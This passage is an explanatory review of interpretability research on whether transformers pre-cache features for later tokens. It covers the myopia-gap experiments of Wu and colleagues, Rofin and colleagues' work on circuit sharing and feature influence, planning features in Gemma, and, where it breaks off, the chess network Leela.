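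A small gap doesn't show that a particular network never pre-caches. Suppose a network could select "wall" either at "on" or one position later, at "a", and would predict equally well either way. The best myopic network would select it at "a", and the gap would be zero. A normally trained network might still pre-cache by selecting it at "on".

The gap can also be small when preparing for later tokens greatly reduces accuracy on present ones. A myopic network predicts present tokens better than the best normal network because it devotes no computation to later ones. Wu and colleagues call this gain the myopia bonus. The myopic network predicts later tokens worse because earlier positions prepared nothing for them, a loss they call the malus. With both counted as positive amounts, the gap is the malus minus the bonus. A malus of 0.32 and a bonus of 0.30 give a gap of only 0.02, although the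 normal network gives up much present accuracy to prepare. A malus of 0.03 and a bonus of 0.01 give the same gap with hardly any trade-off.

Estimating the bonus exactly would take a separate optimisation for each position, and each one would be a full training run. Wu and colleagues therefore measure a local myopia bonus, which starts from one trained network with weights θ*:

local myopia bonus = loss of the trained network − lowest loss at present positions when that network supplies the past

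To estimate how much accuracy on the next token a trained network gives up to prepare for later ones, one can freeze it and train a second network with the same architecture. Whenever the second network attends to an earlier position, it receives the frozen network's key and value. Nothing it computes at one position reaches a later one, so it can devote all its capacity to the next token while still using whatever the frozen network prepared. If it predicts much better than the frozen network, the frozen network was giving up accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones.

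The local bonus does describe a particular network, but it measures how much preparation worsens the network's present predictions rather than how much the network prepares. A network with spare capacity can prepare extensively without making those predictions worse, and its local bonus will then be close to zero.

### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first applied the method to a task where they knew what preparation would look like. At each of 64 positions, the network receives a random number xₙ from a standard normal distribution and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The correct answer depends on the switch:

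- if zₙ = 0, yₙ = xₙ
- if zₙ = 1, yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The network has to repeat its input when the switch is off and add up sin(10x) over the previous ten inputs when it is on. The current answer never includes the current input's sine, so computing sin(10xₙ) at position n can only help at later positions. Because no position can use the sine of its own input, the task also rules out circuit sharing, in which a feature appears where it is useless because the same weights learned it at positions where it is useful.

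Two strategies could solve the task in a network with two layers. In each layer, attention first reads from other positions and the feed-forward part then computes. A small case with three earlier inputs instead of ten shows the difference:

| Position | Input x | Switch z | Correct answer | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | store sin(1) = 0.84 | store no sine |
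| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | store sin(2) = 0.91 | store no sine |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | store sin(−3) = −0.14 | store no sine |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.61 | read 0.84, 0.91 and −0.14, and add them | read 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, compute three sines, and add them |

With pre-caching, the first layer computes one sine at each position, and the second layer reads the stored values and adds them. With brute force, the first layer does nothing useful for the sum, so the second has to fetch the raw inputs and compute all the sines at once (ten in the real task).

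The second strategy is much harder for a small network. Wu and colleagues point out that the error of a fixed-size network can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the function it approximates. That general result probably overstates the difficulty here, because the function is a sum of ten sines and needs about ten times as many neurons as one sine. But reading the inputs is also difficult, because the network has only two attention heads and each returns a weighted average. Averaging ten stored sines preserves their sum, apart from a constant factor, while averaging ten raw inputs tends to make them hard to tell apart.

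Wu and colleagues trained normal and myopic networks on 30 million sequences for each of four values of p. They measured the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. They divided this loss by p because only a fraction p of positions requires a sum. A sine is useless if the switch stays off for the next ten positions, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁰.

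| p | Chance that a stored sine is never needed | Loss, normal training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26 when every position requires a sum. At lower values of p, a network that copied its input correctly and output zero for every sum would also score 1.26. The myopic networks did only slightly better than this, and no better at p = 1. The normal networks came close to the right answers even at p = 0.01, where about nine in ten stored sines are never needed. A small chance of later use was evidently enough for training to produce the feature.

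Slow learning probably doesn't explain this gap. In replies quoted in the *distillation* post, the authors said that the normal network's loss was near zero for most of the run, while the myopic network's loss stayed at its starting level. They couldn't rule out that the myopic network would improve suddenly with more training.

The same figures show that the local bonus is a poor measure of how much a network prepares. At p = 1, the normal network's loss is 0.0074. The loss cannot be negative, so the local bonus can be at most 0.0074, while the estimated gap is about 1.25. The normal network depends almost entirely on prepared sines, but preparing them barely reduces its accuracy on the current prediction.

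### Checking the hidden states

The losses show that the normally trained model learned something that the myopically trained one did not. To test whether it had learned to store sines, Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the hidden states. A probe can sometimes compute a property itself, and they chose the factor of ten in the task to prevent this. A linear probe can only multiply by constants and add, so it can predict sin(bx) from x only as far as the two are correlated. For a standard normal x, their covariance is b·exp(−b²/2). With b = 10, the correlation is below 10⁻²⁰, because the sine rises and falls so many times over the usual range of x that the rises and falls almost cancel out.

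A smaller factor would have made the check unreliable. With b = 1, the correlation between x and the sine would be about 0.92, so a probe could account for 85% of the variation in the sine from a hidden state that contained only x.

In the normally trained networks, the vector entering the first layer at position n was correlated with xₙ but not with any of the sines. After the first layer, a probe could read sin(10xₙ) but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it could also read the earlier sines, which were all correlated with the same direction in the hidden state, as expected if the network had stored their sum. This matches the pre-caching strategy layer by layer, and each sine appears at a position where it can't contribute to the answer. In the myopic network, the correlations looked more like a crude attempt at brute force.

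Together, the losses and the probes are strong evidence that a transformer can learn to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues also conclude that a transformer can't do well on this task without pre-caching, but this holds only for networks of roughly this size. In a larger network, ten attention heads could each fetch one earlier input, and a wide enough feed-forward part could compute all ten sines at once. That network could do the task without pre-caching, so the gap between the losses would shrink on the same data.

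### Multiplication and filler tokens

Wu and colleagues also tried multiplication, where the useful intermediate steps are less obvious. They trained networks with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on 10 million examples with numbers of up to eight digits. They wrote each number with one token per digit, last digit first, and padded it with zeros, so 12 became "2 1 0 0 0 0 0 0". When the first number had at most three digits, both kinds of training gave nearly perfect results. With a four-digit first number and an eight-digit second one, the normal network got 99% of the products right and the myopic network 26%. Neither network could multiply two eight-digit numbers.

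The zeros used to pad the numbers provide a further test. Once a number has ended, predicting another zero is trivial, so a network could use those positions to work on the product. Myopic training does not reward this. Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits to either five or ten places. With the extra zeros, the normal network improved and got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right, while the myopic network's accuracy on the same products fell from 39% to 5%.

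The normal network's improvement fits the idea that it computes during the filler tokens. The myopic network's decline needs another explanation, because failing to use the extra zeros would have left its accuracy unchanged. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make it harder for attention to find the relevant digits. If so, the difference between the two networks on padded numbers reflects both missing preparation and greater difficulty reading the input, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

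## How much do models trained on ordinary text prepare for later tokens?

The sine task was designed so that preparing for later tokens helps, and long multiplication depends on intermediate results that are useful to compute early. Ordinary text may be different, because the words already written could be enough for most predictions. In 2024, Wu and colleagues ran myopic training on ordinary text, with models that were small even then. It reduced the performance of a network of GPT-2's size only slightly, but the reduction grew with model size in a second family of models. In 2026, Rofin and colleagues found a far larger reduction in a much smaller network trained on children's stories, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

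### GPT-2 without preparation

Wu and colleagues used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but trained it from random weights. Their text was 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, each cut to 64 tokens. They compared four versions:

| Version | What a position can use from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | hidden states that training can adapt to later needs | 3.28 |
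| Myopic | hidden states that training adapts only to the present token | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | keys and values from the frozen normal network | 3.26 |
| No context | nothing | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap, the extra loss from training without any incentive to prepare for later tokens, is 0.12. The version without context has a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier positions lowers this to 3.28 in the normal network, a drop of 2.05, and to 3.40 in the myopic network, a drop of 1.93. The myopic network therefore keeps about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of this benefit at this scale.

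The 94% may understate the importance of preparation because the baseline is so weak. A network without context has no access to the preceding words. Much of the 2.05 probably comes from reading those words, which needs no useful computation at the earlier positions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network that could attend to the raw earlier tokens, but not to anything computed from them, reached a loss of 3.80. Computed hidden states would then lower the loss by 0.52 for the normal network and 0.40 for the myopic one, so the myopic network would keep 77% of the benefit.

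The 0.12 difference in loss is also not negligible in absolute terms. It means that the myopic network gives the correct token a probability about 11% lower on average (geometric mean). For a rough comparison, Monea and colleagues trained standard transformers with 379 million and 831 million parameters, and the larger one's loss was 0.11 lower. Those models saw different text and far more of it, but the comparison suggests that a developer would notice a difference of 0.12.

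The training run was also short. The passages total about 294 million tokens, or 2.4 per parameter, while Monea and colleagues cite about 20 per parameter as the best use of computing power. If the myopic network learns slowly, the gap would look too large, but a short run could also underestimate the gap if networks learn to prepare for later tokens only after learning simpler regularities.

Comparing the normal network with the locally myopic version shows how much accuracy on the next token the normal network gives up in order to prepare for later ones. The normal network's loss is 3.28 and the locally myopic version's is 3.26, a difference of only 0.02. Separating prediction from preparation in Monea and colleagues' two-position design also lowered the loss by about 0.02. The two experiments differ in almost every detail, but both suggest that the two purposes interfere with each other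 only slightly. Wu and colleagues mention that the locally myopic network could take over at especially important tokens or near the end of a text, where little or nothing remains to prepare for. The benefit would be modest unless such tokens gain much more than the average of 0.02.

As the sine task showed, a small local bonus doesn't mean that the network prepares little. The training gradient is better evidence that the current prediction matters more than later ones. Wu and colleagues used published checkpoints from the training of Pythia-410M, another language model, to split the gradient into the part that improves each position's own prediction and the part that improves later ones. The first part was larger throughout training, even though the second combines the effects on all later positions. But the size of a gradient is only a rough guide to what the network learns from it, since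 a weak gradient that keeps pointing the same way can build a feature over many steps.

### Why the myopic network starts ahead

The gap between the normal and myopic networks changes over the course of a text, which the averages don't show. Wu and colleagues measured the loss at each position by moving a window along a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books. Both networks did worse on books than on the passages they had trained on, with average losses of 4.67 for the normal network and 4.77 for the myopic one. The myopic network predicted better at the beginning of the window but fell behind as the number of earlier tokens grew.

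We would expect this if normal training uses some capacity for preparation. At the first token there are no earlier hidden states to read, so their lack of preparation doesn't put the myopic network at a disadvantage, and it benefits from having been trained only to predict the present token. At later tokens, the normal network can read more and more states that training has adapted for later use, while the myopic network has none. Wu and colleagues add that the disadvantage may compound, because a late position reads states that other positions computed from still earlier states, and in the myopic network none of these were trained to be useful later.

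Since the early positions pull the average down, the gap must be larger than 0.10 at some later positions. The training passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment can't show whether the gap levels off or keeps widening over thousands of tokens. If it keeps widening, short passages underestimate the gap for models that work with long documents.

### Does the gap grow with size?

Wu and colleagues tested larger models using Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. They trained normal and myopic versions of eight models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile. The gap in loss between the two versions widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* reports a similar pattern on benchmarks, including questions about science and everyday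 physical situations.

These runs differ from the GPT-2 experiment in an important way. Ten million sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch, so Wu and colleagues started all of them from Pythia's published weights, which came from normal training. The two copies of each model were therefore identical at first, with a gap of zero, and any difference arose during the additional training. This could bias the result in either direction:

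- The myopic copy may keep features that it learned earlier because they helped later tokens. Myopic training doesn't reward these features, but it has little reason to remove them if they cost the present prediction almost nothing. The copy then still benefits from preparation, and the gap comes out too small.
- The additional training may damage those features before the network finds a good way to do without them. The myopic copy then does worse than a network that was myopic from the start, and the gap comes out too large.

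The bias may also vary with model size, which matters more for the trend. The additional training data was about 46 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 0.23 for the largest. The largest model may therefore have stayed much closer to its starting point, although its smaller batches meant that it took about eight times as many training steps. The true gap could grow even faster with size than the measured one if the main bias is inherited preparation, but part of the measured growth could be an artefact if the main bias is damage. Training one of the smaller models both from scratch and from its published weights would help to show which bias is larger, but Wu and colleagues report no such comparison.

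The multiplication experiment illustrates a plausible reason why preparation could really grow with model size. With a four-digit first number, the myopic network's accuracy was 100% when the second number had four digits, 70% when it had five and 34% when it had seven, while the normal network's accuracy stayed at 99% or above. A gap appeared only on problems that were hard enough to need preparation but that the normal network could still solve. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers was too hard for both networks. Larger language models can make predictions that smaller ones can't, and some of these may depend on work at earlier positions. Easily predicted tokens, such as "York" after "New", may also play the same role in text as the padding zeros, which helped only the normal network, because they leave capacity at that position for other work. But these are analogies with arithmetic, and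 the Pythia runs don't show which predictions got worse.

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything they compute at a position goes directly toward predicting the next token. If the gap grows with size, making models myopic would worsen predictions most in the largest models, which are also the ones people would most want to make safer or easier to interpret.

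Nobody appears to have published myopic training on ordinary text with a model larger than Pythia-2.8B, which is small by 2026 standards. In the closest experiment, Monea and colleagues trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters from scratch, but their two-position design doesn't remove the incentive to prepare. The design's advantage grows with model size, but the version with extra positions and no separation accounts for essentially all of that growth, since its own improvement rose from 0.021 at the smallest size to 0.048 at the largest. The growth is therefore not evidence that preparation becomes more important as models get larger.

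Their analysis of gradients is more relevant. For each position, they compared the influence of losses at later tokens, up to 512 tokens ahead, with the influence of the loss at its own token. At every distance, later losses had relatively more influence on the positions reserved for preparation than on those of a standard transformer. So ordinary text provides a training signal for preparation, and networks respond to it when they have positions reserved for that purpose. Only myopic training could show how much worse these models would predict without that signal.

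### A much larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues trained tiny networks on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. Averaged over random seeds, the loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76, which is more than six times the gap for GPT-2. These losses correspond to choosing among about 13 and 27 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 and 30 for GPT-2.

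The experiments have little in common apart from the 64-token sequences:

| | Wu and colleagues (GPT-2) | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | MS MARCO passages | simple children's stories |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers per hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Training steps | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences per step | 512 | 1,024 |
| Where myopic training blocks the gradient | before computing keys and values | after computing keys and values |
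| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Rofin and colleagues build on the earlier work but don't discuss why their gap is so much larger, and the 2024 paper makes no prediction for networks this small. Extending the Pythia trend downwards would suggest a smaller gap, but that trend starts at 70 million parameters, and this network has under one million outside its token vectors. Depth may matter more than the parameter count. A position in a 4-layer network can carry out fewer steps by itself than one in a 12-layer network, so it depends more on work already done at earlier positions.

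The text could also contribute. Children's stories repeat the same few characters and objects, so copying a name from earlier in the story should often help. Myopic training can keep a network from learning the induction head, the standard mechanism for such copying. The short training may also matter, since a network that learns slowly has little time to catch up in 1,000 steps. The myopic networks were behind from very early in training, which is consistent with either slow learning or a lasting disadvantage.

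The placement of the block may be the most important difference, and it would be the easiest to test. The later block in Rofin and colleagues' version also limits how well a network learns to read earlier states, so some of the 0.76 may reflect poor reading. Training the same small network with the block in the other place would show how much.

It is also unclear how the 0.76 compares with the total benefit of context, because Rofin and colleagues report no results for a network without access to earlier tokens, so they have no counterpart to the 94% for GPT-2. They conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but their evidence is the loss on existing stories, and a network can get worse at predicting those while still writing coherent stories of its own.

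Despite the large gap, the myopic networks represented grammar about as well as the normal ones. Rofin and colleagues probed the hidden states of both for the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations, such as the subject of a verb, and accuracy hardly differed. The result for parts of speech is weak evidence, because the word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech, as Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo showed. Grammatical relations depend more on the surrounding words, so the result for them is better evidence of what a network can learn without preparing for later tokens.

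The probes also covered how far into the original story a token occurs, a feature that has less to do with grammar. Each training sequence started at a random point in its story, so the network had to infer this from the content rather than from the token's position in the sequence. In the middle layers of the normally trained networks, Rofin and colleagues traced this feature more to the losses at later tokens than to the loss at the next one.

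## Why would a network compute features that do not help its next token?

Rofin and colleagues traced the story-position feature to later losses by splitting the training signal behind it into parts. With the same method, they found another reason, besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, why networks compute apparently useless features. They count a feature as useless for the next token if an optimal next-token predictor could do without it. For example, after "Humpty Dumpty sat on", a network can predict "a" just as well without representing "wall".

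### Three parts of the training signal

A feature here is a direction w in the hidden state r at one position i after one layer k. Its value is the dot product ⟨w, r⟩, the same kind of quantity that a linear probe computes. The gradient of a loss with respect to the weights adds up contributions from every path between them, and only some of these paths run through r. Rofin and colleagues isolate the contribution of those paths by calculating the gradient twice, once as usual and once with a stop-gradient, which treats r as a constant and so blocks every path through it. The difference between the two results is the part of the gradient that passes through r.

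With Lⱼ for the loss at position j, and L′ⱼ for the same loss with the block in place, the parts are:

| Part | Source of the signal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the next-token loss at position i, through r | ∇Lᵢ − ∇L′ᵢ |
| Pre-cached | losses at later positions, through r | Σⱼ>ᵢ (∇Lⱼ − ∇L′ⱼ) |
| Shared | losses at all positions, along paths that bypass r | Σⱼ ∇L′ⱼ |

The three parts add up to the full gradient. In an invented example with a single weight and a text that has one position after i and none before it, the gradient of the loss at i is −0.5, or −0.2 with r held constant. The gradient of the later loss is −0.4, or −0.3 with r held constant. The direct part is then −0.3, the pre-cached part −0.1 and the shared part −0.5, for a total of −0.9.

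The shared part can change the feature at position i, even though it bypasses r, because the network uses the same weights at every position. Suppose the network learns to write "wall" into the hidden state at "a", where "wall" is the correct next word. The same weights also run at "on" and "sat", so "wall" becomes readable one or two tokens early unless something suppresses the feature there. This is circuit sharing, and it fits neither explanation that Wu and colleagues proposed. The early "wall" is not a breadcrumb, because it doesn't help predict "a", and it is not pre-caching, because the network didn't learn it to help later positions.

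Myopic training does not remove circuit sharing, because it still rewards whatever improves the present prediction, summed over all positions. The network can therefore learn a feature that helps at many positions and also compute it at positions where it doesn't help the present prediction. Later positions can then use those copies. The myopic GPT-2 kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which Wu and colleagues attribute to breadcrumbs, but some of it may have come from shared features. The myopia gap still estimates how much the incentive to prepare adds, but it doesn't separate shared features from breadcrumbs. The gradient division used by Monea and colleagues has no separate term for sharing either.

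However, the shared part is broader than its name suggests, because it contains every path that bypasses r, including those that teach the network to prepare at some other position. If the network learns at position 7 to store something for position 9, the same weights may store it at position 5 too. That learning counts toward the shared part of the feature at position 5, although the network originally learned the feature as preparation.

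### Two tasks with a useless phase

To remove circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues trained networks with one set of weights for the positions up to a chosen point and another for the positions after it. The second set can still attend to the hidden states that the first set produces, so under normal training, later losses can adjust the first set to compute features that are useful later. When training is also myopic, nothing after the chosen point can affect the first set. They compare this last case to a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres can't communicate.

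They tested the four combinations on two artificial tasks. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten output tokens that depend on them. Take the input C A B C C A B C A C:

- In Majority, the output repeats the most frequent input token. C occurs five times, so the output is C C C and so on.
- In Conditioned Majority, the output repeats the token that most often followed A. B followed A twice and C followed it once, so the output is B B B and so on.

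If there is a tie, the output tokens come at random from the tied ones.

The network can't predict the random tokens, so nothing it computes about them helps until the tenth, where it has to produce the first output token. Rofin and colleagues looked for one feature in each task. For Majority it was the most frequent token so far, and for Conditioned Majority it was whether the preceding token was A. Both are useless at the first nine positions. The networks had two layers, and each combination ran with ten random seeds. The average accuracy on the first output token was:

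| Task | Normal, one set of weights | Normal, two sets | Myopic, one set | Myopic, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Conditioned Majority | 99% | 100% | 76% | 76% |

Majority needs no preparation, because one attention step at the tenth token can count the earlier ones. Conditioned Majority needs two steps. The first layer has to mark each token that follows an A, and the second has to find the marked tokens and compare how often each occurs. Myopic training doesn't reward a network for making these marks, so the myopic networks never learned the task properly.

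Rofin and colleagues then probed the hidden states after the first layer. During the random phase, probes read both features worst from the myopic networks with two sets of weights. Restoring either pre-caching or circuit sharing made the features easier to read. The myopic networks with a single set of weights matter here because their training did not reward preparing for later tokens, yet they still represented features at positions where those features were useless.

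### Tracing a feature through training

Removing a source shows what a network can learn without it, but not how much each source contributed in an ordinary run. For that, Rofin and colleagues measured influence in four steps:

1. Train the network, then fit a probe to the finished hidden states to get the direction w.
2. Train the network again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order.
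3. At each step, calculate the feature mismatch, ½(⟨w, r_now⟩ − ⟨w, r_final⟩)², which is half the squared difference between the feature's present and final values.
4. Calculate how much the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the weight change each reduce this mismatch, and add up the results over the whole run.

A positive total means this part of the signal pushed the feature towards its final form. The calculation assumes small steps and must be adjusted for Adam, the usual training algorithm, which combines current and past gradients.

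In Majority, the feature came mostly from the shared part during the random phase. This changed abruptly at the tenth token, where the feature starts to matter for the next prediction. The results for Conditioned Majority were less clear. In networks with two sets of weights, the pre-cached part produced the feature, as expected, but the ordinary networks showed no consistent pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared signals from the output phase led the ordinary networks to a less reliable shortcut.

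### Which squares an Othello network learns

Rofin and colleagues used Othello as a more complex test. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and the current board determines which moves are legal. Researchers train networks on lists of moves and then test whether the hidden states represent the board, which the networks never see. Results have differed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found that when trained Othello networks learn a new task from a few examples, they tend to generalise according to the set of legal next moves rather than the full board.

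Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer network on about five million random games. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and as useless otherwise. A square can therefore be useful at one point in a game and useless at another. Probes read the useful squares better at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The 95% confidence intervals for influence suggest why:

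| Part of the signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct influence is clearly positive for the useful squares and indistinguishable from zero for the useless ones. Pre-cached and shared influence are both positive for the useless squares, so the network still learns to represent them, though less well. Going by the midpoints of the intervals, shared influence contributed about 6.4 to the useless squares and pre-cached influence about 1.8. The network therefore represents squares that don't affect the next move mostly because its weights learned to represent them elsewhere.

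This explains both the findings of Vafa and colleagues and the success of board probes, but it rests on a single training run, so the intervals can't show how much the result would vary between runs. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, so it covers only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Rofin and colleagues describe the results for individual squares as noisy. The direct part seemed to become less important relative to the pre-cached part as games went on, but they want more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

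Preparation may still be important in Othello even though the pre-cached numbers are small. A myopic version of the network trained less stably, predicted moves less well and represented the board much worse. This is plausibly because the shared part includes preparation learned at other positions. Myopic training removes this preparation everywhere, whereas the pre-cached row counts only the signal that passes through the hidden state under study.

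### Estimating the balance in a finished model

Repeating the whole training of a large language model for the sake of such measurements would cost too much. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, Rofin and colleagues therefore estimated the balance between pre-cached and direct influence from the finished model. They remove a feature at position i and measure how much the model's predictions change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

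D = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the original probability of each token, q is its probability after the removal, and D is zero if nothing changes. The measure Q(w) compares the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

Q(w) = (sum of D over the predictions after the next one) / (D for the next prediction)

If removing a feature at "on" changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the three after it by 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01, then Q is 0.14/0.02 = 7. A higher Q means the feature affects later predictions more, relative to the next one.

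The link to training depends on several approximations. Near the finished model, a part of the signal influences a feature more if changing the feature raises that part's loss more. The expected rise in loss equals D if the model's probabilities also match the true frequencies of the text. The proof relies on this match and on a first-order approximation. It also treats the matrix that describes how weight changes move the hidden state as a single number, which cancels from the ratio. This is exact only if weight changes move the state equally easily in every direction.

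The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into a few active features from a set of 16,384 at layer 15. For each feature, Rofin and colleagues took texts in which it was strongly active, set it to zero where it peaked, and recorded the predictions over the next ten tokens. They dropped features whose removal barely changed the predictions, which left 14,565.

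Q ranged from 0.002 to 13,710.8. The feature with the highest Q responds to class and method definitions in program code, and one for the article "An" has a Q of only 0.011. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were unusually common at both extremes. Rofin and colleagues suggest that code needs more preparation because the model has to keep track of its formal structure, which could explain the high values. The high values may also be partly due to the many tokens in code that are almost certain, such as a closing bracket. Removing a feature that is most active just before such a token barely changes the next prediction, and dividing by that tiny change gives a very large Q.

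A high Q also doesn't show that a feature is pre-caching, because a shared feature that is useless now and happens to help later would score just as high.

### Do later words come from prepared features?

Wu and colleagues introduced pre-caching as a possible explanation for look-ahead, which means that later tokens can be decoded from an earlier state. If pre-caching is the main explanation, a probe for later tokens should draw mostly on features with a high Q. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one from Gemma's hidden states. Each map produces a new vector, which Gemma's own last step converts into token probabilities.

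They then identified the directions in the hidden state that each map amplifies most. For every feature, they measured the angle between its direction and the space these directions span. A small angle means the map reads the feature strongly. They then calculated the rank correlation between this alignment and Q across all features.

The correlation was negative for every map, so the linear predictors relied more on features that mainly affect the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and conclude that look-ahead arises because predictions at different positions need similar features, not because of implicit planning.

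The result counts against the idea that prepared features supply most of the information a linear probe reads about tokens a few positions ahead. It also fits the small myopia gap in GPT-2, which came from a very different method. But the conclusion about planning goes further than the evidence supports.

Both hypotheses are about why training produced a feature, but Q describes only the finished model. A feature might first develop because it helps later tokens, then become useful for the next one as the layers above learn to read it. Its Q would be low at the end of training, although it started as preparation. Influence did change during training in the story networks, where the pre-cached signal began to affect the story-position feature only partway through. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that Q applies only to the region around the final model.

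The choice of predictor may matter just as much. Pal and colleagues' results for GPT-J suggest that linear maps can miss much of the information about later words, and we can't tell from the Gemma test which features carry the missed information. Angles are also an indirect measure, because a map can be closely aligned with a feature that is rarely active. It would be more direct to remove features and measure how much worse the predictor becomes.

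The predictor could also favour low-Q features for a reason unrelated to planning. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined how features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B connect to the rest of the network. Some features push the output towards a coherent group of tokens, such as different spellings of one word. In most layers, these features took less part in the next layer's attention than other features, although the two groups overlapped a great deal. Attention is the only route to later positions, so such features may tend to have a low Q. They may also be easy for the look-ahead maps to use, since the maps have to end in token probabilities. The maps can in principle translate any direction, so they need not favour these features, and Liu and Deng didn't study look-ahead. But if both tendencies hold, they could produce a negative correlation even if the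 model also prepared for later tokens through other features.

A correlation over 14,565 features could also hide a small number that do something different. Even 100 planning features would be less than 1% of the total. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, searched for such features in the same model, using a different set of sparse autoencoders. A feature counted as planning if it met two conditions:

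- Its direction, passed through the model's last step, ranks a later word among its top tokens.
- Suppressing it changes the next token and at least one token between that and the later word, and the later word disappears from the output.

They applied this to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They found planning in 13 and classified 11 as improvisation, where the relevant features had an effect only immediately before the word. They left the other 36 unclassified.

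In one task, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before the model wrote its first line of code, features for "sort" were already active at layer 17. It then wrote "digits" and sorted the list. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model began with "max" instead, never sorted the list, and failed the task.

These features represent a later word, but they also changed the next token, which lowers Q, so Rofin and colleagues' measure could classify them as direct. Under Wu and colleagues' definitions, they could be breadcrumbs, like a noun worked out early to choose between "a" and "an". A feature can therefore be both a breadcrumb and part of a plan, so evidence that look-ahead comes mostly from immediately useful features can't rule out this kind of planning.

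Some of the 13 cases are less convincing than others. In another task, the model had to compute a tetrahedral number, and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instruction, at the lowest layer. But "find" comes before "tetrahedral number", and attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state there can't contain a plan for that formula. Suppressing the feature may have disrupted the answer in some other way. The "sort" features are better candidates because the model had read the whole task by then. Calculating Q for them, and checking whether a linear predictor uses them, would directly test whether the average hides planning features.

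## Does the chess network Leela look ahead before it chooses a move?

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, ablation and a probe to find out whether Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move. One of their chess puzzles is enough to explain all three methods.

Letters name the columns of a chessboard from a to h, and numbers name the rows from 1 to 8. It is White's turn. White has a knight on f4, a rook on d4 and a queen on b3, and Black's king is in the corner on h8. White can force checkmate in three moves, counting each player's turn as one move:

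1. White's knight goes to g6, where it attacks the king.
2. Black's pawn on h7 captures the knight, which is the only possible reply.
3. White's rook goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate along the h column, which the pawn has just left.

At the start, the rook can't reach h4 because White's own knight is in the way. The knight move at first just loses a knight, and it wins only because of what the rook can do afterwards.

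### The network and its training

The full Leela program searches a tree of possible continuations and uses a neural network to evaluate them. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, so it had only a single pass through its layers to choose each move. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller Leela network has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

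Leela has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Each square has a hidden state of 768 numbers, and there are 360 attention heads, 24 in each layer. The input for a square includes the piece on it and a list of the squares that at least one type of piece could reach from there in one move on an empty board, so the network doesn't have to learn the geometry of chess moves.

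To score a move, the network uses the final hidden states of just two squares: the source, which the piece leaves, and the target, where it lands. It turns each state into a vector and takes the dot product:

score(f4 → g6) = source vector(f4) · target vector(g6)

A softmax over the legal moves converts these scores into probabilities. Anything Leela computes about the rook on h4 must therefore reach f4 or g6 by the last layer to affect the knight move. Because the network scores present moves from their source and target squares, Jenner and colleagues hypothesized that it might also represent future moves on those moves' source and target squares.

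Leela's training target comes from search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a later study of the same network, describe how this works. In games that Leela plays against itself, the search starts from the current board and goes down the tree many times. At each board it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

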